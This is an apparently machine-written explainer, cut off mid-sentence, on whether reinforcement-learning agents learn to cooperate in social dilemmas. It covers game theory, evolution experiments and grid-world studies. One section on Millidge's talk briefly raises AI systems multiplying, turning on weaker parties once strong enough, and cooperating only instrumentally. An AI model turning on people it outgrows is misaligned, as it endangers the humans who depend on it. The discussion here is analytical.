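# Testing whether cooperation emerges among agents trained by reinforcement learning

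## Social dilemmas and agents that learn by reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error to obtain more reward. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs. Other researchers use it to study an old question from economics and biology, which is when agents that each pursue their own reward come to cooperate. Agents have learned to cooperate in some experiments but not in others. One interpretation is that cooperation is a likely result of competition among capable learners. Another is that it is contingent on particular rewards, surroundings or partners that could easily have been different. The debate also draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

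### Learning from reward

A simulated agent foraging for berries comes to a fork in a path. The left branch leads to a bush with two berries and the right branch to a bush with three. The berries grow back between trips, and the agent receives one point per berry. The rule that turns berries into points is the reward function. A designer wrote this rule, doing the work that evolution did for animals. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and it learns by changing that policy to earn more points.

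Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation. The entry is an estimate of the total reward that will follow. After every action the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, $r$ is the resulting reward and $s'$ is the next situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count: a point one step away is worth $\gamma$ points now, and a point two steps away is worth $\gamma^2$. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and each trip ends at the bush, the estimate for "right" rises from 0 to 0.3 after one visit and to 0.57 after two, and it approaches 3 with more visits. The agent usually takes the action with the highest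 estimate but sometimes picks at random, since otherwise it might keep going to the left bush just because it went there first.

A second forager that learns in the same way now joins the first at the fork, and two agents at the same bush split its berries. If both go right, each gets 1.5 berries, less than the two berries on the left. Both agents then lower their estimates for "right" and may turn left, where each gets one berry while the three on the right go uneaten. The bushes have not changed, but the value of going right now depends on the other agent's policy, and both policies are changing as the agents learn.

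An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), who trained such agents for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, described this assumption as a kind of bounded rationality, because neither agent reasons about the other's learning. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, note that a single Q-learner with a finite table provably reaches the best policy, given suitable learning rates. That proof requires a stationary environment. With several learners, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the environment is stationary only while the others' policies are fixed, and those policies change during training. Researchers still use independent learners, partly because the obvious alternative is to learn a value for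 every combination of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### What makes a dilemma

The two foragers' interests conflict only a little. If both bushes held three berries, their interests would not conflict at all. Each would want the bush the other had not chosen, and they would only have to settle who goes where. This is a coordination problem, which can be hard to solve, but no agent in it gains by letting the other down.

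A social dilemma contains such a gain. In the standard version two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and four payoffs describe the result. $R$, the reward, goes to each if both cooperate; $P$, the punishment, goes to each if both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets $T$, the temptation, and the cooperator gets $S$, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma when it meets these conditions:

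- $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- $2R > T + S$: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), or both: there is a reason to defect, either to exploit a cooperator or to avoid being exploited.

Chicken, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ in which reasons players have to defect. The payoffs for chicken and the stag hunt are from Leibo and colleagues, and those for the prisoner's dilemma are the ones Garrido-Merchán uses.

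| Game | T | R | P | S | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Greed |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Fear |

The stag hunt is close to a coordination game. A player gains nothing by defecting on a partner who cooperates, and the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about whether the partner will cooperate. The game still counts as a social dilemma because cooperating is risky.

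The prisoner's dilemma is the hard case for cooperation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a better deal for confessing (defecting), whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had kept silent (cooperated). In the table, a player gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

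Du and colleagues use football to show how a small change in reward can move a game from one category to another. Players who care only about winning face a coordination problem, and a striker will pass whenever passing is more likely to produce a goal. If each player gets a bonus for every goal they score, their motives are mixed, and the striker may shoot when passing would be better. If the opposing manager offers a much larger sum to whoever scores the first own goal, each player's interest directly conflicts with the team's, and the game becomes a social dilemma. This distinction affects how experiments should be interpreted. Robots that learn to carry a table together for a shared reward have solved an often difficult problem, but none of them had a reason to act against the group.

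### Playing again and again

Repeating the game changes the players' incentives. Suppose the two players meet in every round and discount later payoffs by a factor of $\gamma$ per round. Mathematically, $\gamma$ can equally be the probability that another round will follow. Suppose also that both players follow a policy called grim trigger, in which each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever.

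If both keep to it, each collects 3 in every round:

$$3 + 3\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\gamma}$$

A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation holds when the first sum is at least as large as the second:

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

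Garrido-Merchán calculates the totals on either side of the threshold. At $\gamma = 0.4$ cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting 5.67. At 0.5 both are worth 6.0, and at 0.6 cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. If $\gamma$ is read as the chance of meeting again, a value of one half means that the relationship lasts only two rounds on average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash pointed out that grim trigger is an equilibrium in his comments on a draft report of the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, run in 1950.

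Players must be more patient to sustain cooperation when retaliation is milder. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, punishes each defection only once, so a player can exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating. At $\gamma = 0.6$, alternating against tit-for-tat yields 7.81, compared with 7.5 from steady cooperation, and it keeps this advantage until $\gamma$ reaches $2/3$. An agent that cannot observe what happened last round cannot retaliate, so the only equilibrium between two such agents is mutual defection, however patient they are. As Garrido-Merchán remarks, an experimenter who finds defection at $\gamma = 0.4$ and cooperation at $\gamma = 0.6$ has therefore measured the threshold and learned nothing about the learning algorithm.

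### From existence to learning

The calculation proves that a cooperative equilibrium exists, because two patient players who already follow grim trigger have no reason to stop. It does not show how players who start with other strategies would get there. Two players who always defect have no reason to stop either, since a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. There are many other equilibria. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce, provided each player gets more than the 1 that defecting guarantees. These include lopsided pairs, such as 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other. It is therefore not very informative to know only that learners "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated game, since which one they reach depends on how they learn.

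Trial and error is poorly suited to finding cooperative strategies. Suppose an independent learner's partner defects except when exploring, and explores by picking at random one time in ten, so that it cooperates in one round out of twenty. The learner then averages 0.15 points a round for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. Even when the partner happens to cooperate, the learner gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Trying a complete reciprocal strategy doesn't help either. An agent that plays grim trigger against an unconditional defector gets one point less in the first round than if it had defected, then defects from then on and never makes up the loss. Reciprocating benefits an agent only once another agent also reciprocates, so the first to try it among defectors does worse than if it had kept defecting.

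Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, calculate how much a partner must already reciprocate before learning favours cooperation. Cooperating lowers the player's payoff by $c$ and raises the partner's by $b$. A partner's degree of reciprocity, $r$, is how much likelier it is to cooperate after the player cooperates than after the player defects. Cooperation brings back $br$ on average, so cooperating more raises the player's payoff only if $r$ exceeds $c/b$. Against unconditional defectors $r$ is zero, and learning pushes towards defection however large the benefit. They simulated 2,500 agents with $c/b$ at one half, each adjusting its strategy in the direction that most improved its average payoff against everyone. When all the agents learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied around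 the same average, it reached a generous form of tit-for-tat and nearly the best possible payoffs, because the slow learners were still reciprocating when reciprocity became advantageous. But the agents started from random strategies, so some were reciprocators from the outset, and each agent knew exactly which change would improve its payoff. The simulations therefore do not address the harder problem of starting among defectors and learning from noisy experience.

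In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) ran pairs of Q-learners that remembered one round and never stopped exploring, across 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. With one round of memory, the game has at most three equilibria in which both players follow the same strategy: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. A win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise, so a pair can recover from a stray defection. Cooperation predominated in part of the range, broadly where the players were patient and the payoff for mutual cooperation was high. Pairs sustained it mainly through win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger, the strategy in the textbook proof, was practically absent, probably because the players kept exploring. After one stray defection,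 two grim-trigger players with this short memory keep defecting until both happen to cooperate in the same round.

Q-learners tend to find the cooperative strategy win-stay, lose-shift, but it is not an equilibrium when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who defects once against it and then returns to it gets 5 and then 1, while steady cooperation gives 3 in both rounds. After that, the two paths are the same. Cooperating is therefore better only if $3 + 3\gamma > 5 + \gamma$, which would require a discount factor $\gamma$ above 1. Q-learners hardly ever find the cooperative strategy that is an equilibrium with these payoffs.

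In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that Q-learning can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift when the payoffs make that strategy an equilibrium. Their agent plays a copy of itself, with one table of estimates choosing both players' moves. It starts with too high an estimate of the reward for cooperating after mutual defection. As the players defect, the estimate for defecting falls to the low reward it actually gives, until cooperating looks better. Because the players share the table, they switch at the same time and both get the higher reward for mutual cooperation. The result is sound, but the shared table removes the obstacle to cooperation, which is the risk of going first. Two separate learners have no guarantee that both will try cooperation in the same round.

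### What "emerges" means

Suppose a designer gives each player the sum of both players' points. Each player then gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one defects and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating is better whatever the partner does, and any competent learner will find this out. A smaller change is enough, because defecting never beats cooperating if each agent values the other's points at least two-thirds as much as its own. Agents trained on such rewards may cooperate reliably, but the designer removed the dilemma before training began, so their behaviour is evidence only that the learning algorithm works.

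A behaviour emerges when it appears even though the reward function does not directly reward it. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that eventually leads to reward, so cooperation must still bring some indirect benefit to last. When each agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is rewarded only for its own points, the reward function has no term for cooperation, and an agent that cooperates earns fewer points in that round than it would by defecting. If two agents trained this way settle into cooperation, they do so because each has learned a policy that makes it worthwhile for the other to keep cooperating.

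## What would count as evidence for or against contingency

Agents rewarded only for their own points can learn either to cooperate or to defect, so the dispute is about how common cooperation is and what it depends on. Convergence is the claim that cooperation appears across most plausible rewards, environments and learning methods, and contingency is the claim that it does not.

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for a form of convergence. The talk responds to "Meditations on Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's essay about competition among many agents. As Millidge presents it, Alexander worries that AI systems able to copy themselves would multiply until resources ran short. Systems that spent resources on anything except growth would then lose out, until growth was the only value left.

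Millidge answers that this kind of competition produced humans, who do not value only growth. A group whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who fight one another, so competition favours traits that hold groups together. On this account, affection leads animals to help those who will help them in return, anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, and Millidge thinks societies of AI systems might develop similar arrangements.

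### Six conditions that an experiment can change

Millidge claims that cooperative values evolve under certain conditions. The talk lists six, and an experimenter can vary each one.

| Condition | Millidge's reason | What an experiment can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | The strongest agent's strength relative to the rest |
| Positive-sum interaction | Both sides can gain from a deal | How far one agent's gain is another's loss |
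| A need to police defection | Many values exist to deter cheating | The chance that others notice a defection |
| Memory and reputation | Partners can respond to past conduct | How much of the past agents observe, and whether they recognise one another |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate | The size and number of messages |
| Limited computation | Agents need general rules because they cannot work out every case | How many steps ahead an agent can plan |

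Millidge distinguishes an agent stronger than any other from one stronger than all the others together. Suppose four agents have strength 1 and a fifth has strength $k$. At $k = 3$, the fifth can beat any single opponent but loses if the other four combine, so it still has a reason to keep agreements. At $k = 5$, it can beat all four together, so it no longer has that reason. If Millidge is right, the fifth agent's cooperation may weaken as $k$ rises above 1, but it should collapse only after $k$ passes 4. An experiment with two agents cannot test this prediction, because each agent has only one opponent and the two kinds of advantage are the same.

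The need for policing and the limit on computation matter more for the values that accompany cooperation than for cooperation itself. If AI systems could read one another's internal states, deception might become impossible. Millidge expects such a world to be extremely cooperative, but many human values would disappear because they would have nothing left to prevent. Agents with enough computing power might calculate in each case whether to defect. Even if they never found it worthwhile, they would have no use for a rule against stealing, which Millidge regards as a shortcut for agents that cannot do the calculation. An experimenter who only counted cooperative acts could miss both changes.

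Millidge's talk overstates what theory shows about memory by calling forgiving tit-for-tat the optimal strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best strategy depends on the partner. The transcript also describes tit-for-tat as opening with defection, but the standard version opens with cooperation. Two players who open with defection and then copy each other will never cooperate unless one of them forgives. Memory therefore makes cooperation possible without making it likely, so an experimenter has to start agents from several different policies to learn how often they end up cooperating.

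AI systems could meet the six conditions better or worse than humans do. Millidge points out that they may have longer memories, exchange internal states instead of words and inspect each other's code. But a system whose only goal is paperclips and one whose only goal is staplers have less to trade than two humans who each want many things, and gaps in capability could become very large.

### Caring about a partner or finding one useful

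One commenter on the transcript objects that Millidge conflates two distinctions. The first is between caring about a friend for the friend's own sake and finding friendly behaviour useful for some other goal. The second applies only to useful behaviour, and is between a habit worked out earlier and a fresh calculation. The commenter considers habits fragile. A child who relies on parents for lifts soon stops asking for them after growing up, and someone who has walked the same way for decades changes gait at once in high heels. The commenter expects agents that cooperate by calculation to turn on their allies as soon as it benefits them, and agents that cooperate by habit to do so only a little later. The commenter thinks that only intrinsic caring, which evolution gave to humans, is robust enough to count as real friendship.

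In reinforcement learning, the first distinction depends on the reward function. Instrumental cooperation lasts only until the agent notices that cooperating no longer benefits the agent itself. An intrinsic prosocial drive is a term in the reward function that makes another agent's welfare rewarding in itself. (Steven Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) takes innate human drives as a possible starting point for making a hypothetical brain-like AI safe.) Agents with and without such a drive may behave identically while cooperation benefits the agents themselves. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to remove that benefit and see whether they keep cooperating.

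Suppose a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 ignores future rewards and values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1. If the payoff for cooperating suddenly drops to 0, the agent's estimate for cooperating falls by a tenth with each attempt, to 2.7, then 2.43, and so on. It drops below 1 at the eleventh attempt, and the agent switches to defection. If the agent also has a drive worth 2 points whenever its partner benefits, the estimate starts at 5 and falls towards 2, which is still above 1, so the agent never switches. An agent without this drive that planned each move from an accurate model of the payoffs would switch at once.

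This test works only if the agents are still learning. Researchers often fix the agents' policies when training ends and then test them. An agent with a fixed policy will keep up a useless habit indefinitely, which would look the same as an intrinsic drive.

A commenter also makes the broader argument that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agrees, but replies that competition can produce goodness under some circumstances, as it did in human evolution. Millidge thinks cooperation may still be "a fairly large attractor", meaning an outcome that many starting points lead to, but concedes that this cooperation need not involve humans or lead to values that humans consider good. Another commenter adds that human cooperation developed among people of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging.

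The concession leaves the narrower claim that agents of comparable strength will usually come to cooperate with one another. Experiments with learning agents can address this claim, but even if it is true, it would offer little reassurance to anyone much weaker than the agents.

### Rerunning evolution

Biologists have a similar dispute about evolution. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life were rerun from an early point, nothing like humans would evolve. He regretted that nobody could perform this experiment, but biologists have since performed many small versions of it, mostly with microbes. Blount, Lenski and Losos review them in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018). They note that researchers have taken Gould's "contingency" in two ways, which call for different experiments. It can mean that identical starting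 points lead to different outcomes, or that an outcome depends on a particular earlier history.

One way biologists test for contingency is to let identical populations evolve under identical conditions. The longest-running example began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from a single cell line, in a medium with limited glucose. After more than 65,000 generations, all 12 grew faster and had larger cells than their ancestor. Many had mutations in the same genes, though rarely the same mutations. Only one population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which took more than 31,000 generations, although the medium had always contained citrate and the ability was highly beneficial. The equivalent with learning agents is to repeat the training with the same reward function and environment and change only the random seed, a number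 that fixes a program's random choices, including the agents' initial settings and their exploration.

Blount and other researchers then tested whether the citrate-eaters had needed one very rare mutation or a series of them. They had frozen samples of the population as it evolved, so they revived bacteria from 16 points in its history and let them evolve again, thousands of times. Citrate-eaters reappeared only among the descendants of bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation had evidently made the trait more likely to evolve. Later work found that the trait was slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, became harmful as the bacteria adapted to glucose, and then became slightly beneficial again. Researchers can run the same test on agents by saving copies during training and restarting from each. If only the later copies learn to cooperate, cooperation depended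 on something the agents had already learned. Reciprocity is a likely candidate, since it benefits an agent only when its partners already reciprocate.

A third design puts populations with different histories in the same new environment. In an experiment the review describes, Travisano and colleagues (1995) took bacteria from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and used each sample to start three new populations on maltose, another sugar. At first the bacteria differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but within 1,000 generations the differences had mostly gone. In some other experiments the differences lasted. Blount and colleagues conclude that selection has less power to erase differences when populations have spent longer apart or have diverged in more distinct environments. The same finding weakens Millidge's argument that affection in many species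 of mammal is evidence of convergence, because mammals are related and may share the machinery for it.

The experiments also suggest measuring more than how often agents cooperate. Evolution was usually more repeatable in fitness than in the underlying traits and genes, and populations that were equally fit in their own environment often differed in fitness in other environments. Similarly, two groups of agents might cooperate equally often, one through tit-for-tat and the other through win-stay, lose-shift. The difference might show only when the payoffs changed or the agents met partners they had never encountered in training.

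### Separating the causes

In *Replaying the tape of life*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, Losos says there is little use in adding more cases to the lists of convergence and non-convergence. The question is why convergence happens in some cases and not others. To answer it, biologists split the differences between outcomes into parts and attribute each part to a cause.

*The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, a study of antibiotic resistance, explains how to distinguish selection from chance in populations that start out identical. If the average of a trait rises but the populations stay alike, the likely cause is natural selection. If the average stays the same but the populations diverge, the cause is chance. If the average rises and the populations diverge, both are at work. When the populations have different ancestors, biologists also look for the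 effect of history by checking whether the initial differences persist.

Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022) combined these comparisons in one experiment, reported in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*. They took four natural strains of *E. coli* and made three more versions of each, each with a single added mutation, which gave 16 founders. Each founder started three populations in each of four environments, and the resulting 192 populations evolved for 2,000 generations. Populations with the same founder and environment ended up much alike, and with one exception the effects of chance were not significant. The strain had a large effect, and in two of the environments it contributed more to final fitness than adaptation did.

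Part of that effect was there from the start, because the strains began with different fitness. When Smith and colleagues looked at the *gain* in fitness instead, the effect of strain shrank but remained significant in three of the four environments. Among versions of the same strain, the fitter ones usually gained less, but this pattern did not hold across strains. Evolution was therefore repeatable from any one starting point but hard to predict from one starting point to another. Likewise, getting the same result each time the same agents are trained with a different random seed does not show that cooperation is convergent.

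An experiment with learning agents could cross reward functions with environments in the same way. The numbers that follow are invented. Combining three reward functions, none of which rewards cooperation, with three environments gives nine combinations, and running each with ten random seeds gives 90 runs. The table shows the percentage of opportunities to cooperate that agents take at the end of training.

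| Reward function (invented data) | Same partner throughout | New partners with known records | New partners without records | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 95 | 80 | 20 | 65 |
| Own points plus a bonus for novelty | 95 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Own points, with losses counted double | 65 | 35 | 5 | 35 |
| Average | 85 | 55 | 25 | 55 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The averages for the three environments lie 30 above, level with and 30 below the overall average of 55, so the environment contributes

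$$\frac{30^2 + 0^2 + 30^2}{3} = 600.$$

The averages for the reward functions lie 10 above, 10 above and 20 below, which contributes 200. If the two effects simply added up, agents rewarded for their own points would cooperate 65% of the time with new partners whose records they knew. The table has 80%. Four of the nine combinations miss the sum by 15 in this way, and the other five match it. This interaction between reward and environment contributes $4 \times 15^2 / 9 = 100$. Suppose finally that runs with the same reward and environment differ from their average by about 10 points, which adds another 100 for the seeds. The total is 1,000, of which the environment accounts for 60%, the reward function for 20%, the interaction for 10% and chance for 10%. (A full analysis would also correct for the noise in averages of only ten runs.)

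In this imaginary experiment, cooperation depends heavily on conditions and very little on luck. But the percentages also depend on which conditions the experimenter included. Without the third environment, average cooperation rises from 55% to 70%, and the environment's share of the variance falls from 60% to 38%. A supporter of convergence could object that real agents will nearly always have records of one another, and a critic could reply that they often will not. They would be disagreeing about which environments are plausible, which these statistics don't measure.

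Different sets of runs can also produce the same average. Agents in one combination might cooperate 50% of the time in all ten runs, or all the time in five runs and never in the other five. In the second case, the variance among seeds would be 2,500, and the outcome would be contingent in Gould's first sense because identical conditions would lead to opposite results.

Chance may matter less in larger simulated worlds. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes work at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents with small neural networks evolved by mutation and survival alone, without a reward function. Useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then disappeared in small worlds because of early accidents, but the results were more stable in worlds with tens of thousands of agents. The researchers studied foraging and fighting, so the finding may not apply to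 cooperation, but it is a reason to repeat a small experiment at a larger scale before concluding that cooperation is a matter of luck.

### What different results would support

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Agents cooperate in most runs, across many rewards, environments and learning methods | Convergence |
| Agents cooperate in nearly all runs in some environments and in almost none in others | Contingency on the environment, though the outcome is predictable |
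| Identical conditions lead to cooperation with some seeds and defection with others | Contingency on chance |
| Agents with different training histories reach similar levels of cooperation in a shared environment | Convergence within that environment |
| Only copies saved late in training go on to cooperate | Contingency on earlier learning |
| Agents cooperate only if their reward includes others' good | Competition is not enough, and cooperation needs an intrinsic drive |
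| Cooperation vanishes when defection becomes undetectable | Instrumental cooperation that depends on policing |
| An agent stops cooperating once it is stronger than all the others together | Instrumental cooperation that depends on a balance of power |
| Cooperation continues after it has stopped paying | An intrinsic drive, a habit not yet unlearned, or failure to notice the change |
| Agents never cooperate in 20 runs of one set-up | A low rate of cooperation in that set-up only |

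If cooperation vanished when defection became undetectable, the result would support both sides to some extent. Millidge's account predicts it, because partners cannot punish what they do not notice, but it would also mean that cooperation is contingent on monitoring. The two sides would then agree on the cause, but not on how often agents outside the laboratory can monitor one another. It would be more surprising if cooperation survived, since self-interested partners could no longer retaliate. Before drawing a conclusion from that result, the experimenter would have to check that the agents had noticed the change and had enough time to respond.

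If cooperation stops, that does not show what had sustained it. A more direct check is to force one trained agent to defect and watch how the others respond.

### How much a few runs can establish

If each run has a probability $p$ of ending in cooperation, the chance that 20 runs with different seeds all end in defection is $(1-p)^{20}$. This is about 0.04 for $p = 0.15$, 0.12 for $p = 0.10$, and 0.36 for $p = 0.05$. By convention, researchers rule out a rate only if it would produce such a result less than one time in 20, so 20 defections leave open any cooperation rate up to about 14%. A common shortcut estimates this limit as three divided by the number of runs, which gives 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs that all end in defection.

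Even this limit applies only to the set-up tested. Twenty seeds in one grid world sample that world's possible outcomes and give no information about other worlds, rewards or learning methods. To learn about those, it is usually better to spread 20 runs over several set-ups than to use them all on one.

A single run in which agents cooperate proves that cooperation can emerge under that run's conditions, provided the reward function did not reward cooperation itself. It is weak evidence of how common cooperation is, because even an outcome that occurs in only 5% of runs will sometimes occur in the first. Researchers may also adjust an experiment until something interesting happens, in which case the run they report is not a random sample.

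A single failure proves even less, because it has many possible causes. The agents may have explored too little, or their networks may have been too small to represent a reciprocal strategy. Training the same agents on the team's total reward is a useful control because it removes the dilemma. If they still fail to cooperate, the learning method is at fault, and the original failure is no evidence about self-interest. The training may also have been too short. Stopping the *E. coli* experiment at generation 30,000 would have given 12 failures out of 12 for growth on citrate.

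## Self-interested learners in the Gathering and Wolfpack games

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are equally easy, since each is a single move. Outside such games, an agent usually has to learn how to do either, and one may be much harder to learn than the other. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues studied this difference by training pairs of independent learners in two grid-world games, Gathering and Wolfpack. Each agent was a deep Q-network, which replaces Q-learning's table of action values with a neural network that estimates those values from an image. The agent saw a window of 16 by 21 squares around itself. It could step in four directions, turn, fire a beam or stand still, and it learned only from its own points.

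### Apples and wolves

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each, and an apple grows back some time after an agent takes it. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears for a set number of steps, called a time-out. Hits neither earn nor cost points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself during the time-out. Leibo and colleagues treated frequent firing as defection and varied how long apples took to grow back and how long time-outs lasted. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or time-outs were longer. These differences appeared early and mostly persisted. When further training changed the rate of fire, it nearly always raised it.

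In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. (The idea is that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers.) A bigger bonus or a wider radius led to more joint captures. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. This cooperation is only partly emergent, because the wolves were given a larger reward for joint captures, though they still had to learn how to arrive together.

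To check that these games were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues reduced each one to a payoff matrix. For Gathering, they took peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and aggressive policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long time-outs. They played every pairing of these policies and averaged the points until the estimates of $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$ settled. Most of the Gathering settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one spends much of the game in time-out, whereas two aggressive agents keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with games of chicken and stag hunts.

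### Capacity and patience

A payoff matrix describes a choice between two finished policies, but the agents had to learn their policies gradually. The same change to the agents can therefore have different effects in Gathering and Wolfpack, even if both games have the same kind of matrix.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) compared agents with two sizes of neural network. Agents with the larger network defected more in Gathering, at every level of scarcity, and less in Wolfpack. To explain this, Leibo and colleagues suggest that the harder skill is aggression in Gathering and joint hunting in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent has to aim at a moving rival to attack it, but can pick apples while almost ignoring it. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone without paying attention to its partner.

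This counts against any simple claim that smarter agents cooperate more. Extra capacity helped the agents learn whichever profitable behaviour was more complicated, and in Gathering that was attacking. The small-network agents may have been peaceful partly because they were less able to learn to attack. The comparison covers only two sizes of a very small network (the standard one had two layers of 32 units). The agents also acted on their current view and had no memory of earlier events, so a larger network could not have used its capacity to track a partner's past behaviour. Greater capacity might favour cooperation among agents that can remember, but the Gathering result shows that it does not always do so.

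A higher discount factor, which makes agents more patient, made them defect more readily in both games, even though it makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues suggest that tagging a rival in Gathering is a kind of investment. Suppose that stopping to aim loses an agent one apple now and brings two extra apples 20 steps later. At a discount factor of 0.99 those two apples are worth 1.64 now, which is more than the apple lost, but at 0.9 they are worth only 0.24. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents left each other alone, because they couldn't have eaten the rival's share anyway.

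### A shared orchard

Gathering has only two agents and its apples always return, so it cannot show what happens when a group exhausts its resource. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put 12 independent deep Q-learners in an orchard where apples grow back only near other apples. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of producing an apple if more than four others lie within two squares, a 1% chance if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none. A stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can again fire a beam, which removes whoever it hits for 25 steps.

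Individual scores show little about the state of such a group, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures. In their definitions, $R^i$ is the number of points agent $i$ collects in an episode of $T$ steps, and $N$ is the number of agents.

- Efficiency is the group's total points per step, $\sum_i R^i / T$.
- Equality is $1 - \dfrac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$, which is 1 when all agents collect the same amount. Two agents with 30 and 10 apples score 0.75.
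- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a steady harvest scores about 500, and a steady harvest that ends halfway scores about 250.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play. If three of the 12 are always in time-out, it is 9.

Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes the agents wandered, picked the apples they came across and learned not to use the beam, and the orchard stayed healthy. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level, while peace steadily declined. The agents had learned to shoot one another, first when apples were scarce and later when apples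 were more plentiful. Several agents were always in time-out, so fewer were picking and the trees could regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' final policies were much less sustainable.

In another version, only one agent had the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the other 11 generally stripped the rest of the map. When all 12 agents had beams and the map had walled regions with one entrance each, inequality rose because the first agent to learn to guard a region could keep most of its apples. The others eventually caught up on one such map, but they never did on another where one region was richer.

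Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource, without the bargaining and consensus-building that humans use. The recovery was emergent, since agents were not rewarded for sustainability. But it is doubtful evidence of cooperation, because no agent learned to hold back for the group's sake. Agents fired for their own benefit, and the trees benefited as a side effect. Comparing groups with different numbers of shooters late in training, Perolat and colleagues found that an agent always did better by adopting a policy that used the beam, although the group would have collected the most if seven agents had not used it, so the dilemma was now about firing beams instead of picking apples.

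### When valuing the future helps

The orchard and Gathering are too complicated for an exact theory. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied simpler games in which they could prove when cooperation is stable, meaning that learning restores it after a small disturbance. In their repeated game both players remember the last round, and $b$ and $c$ are again the benefit and cost of cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if

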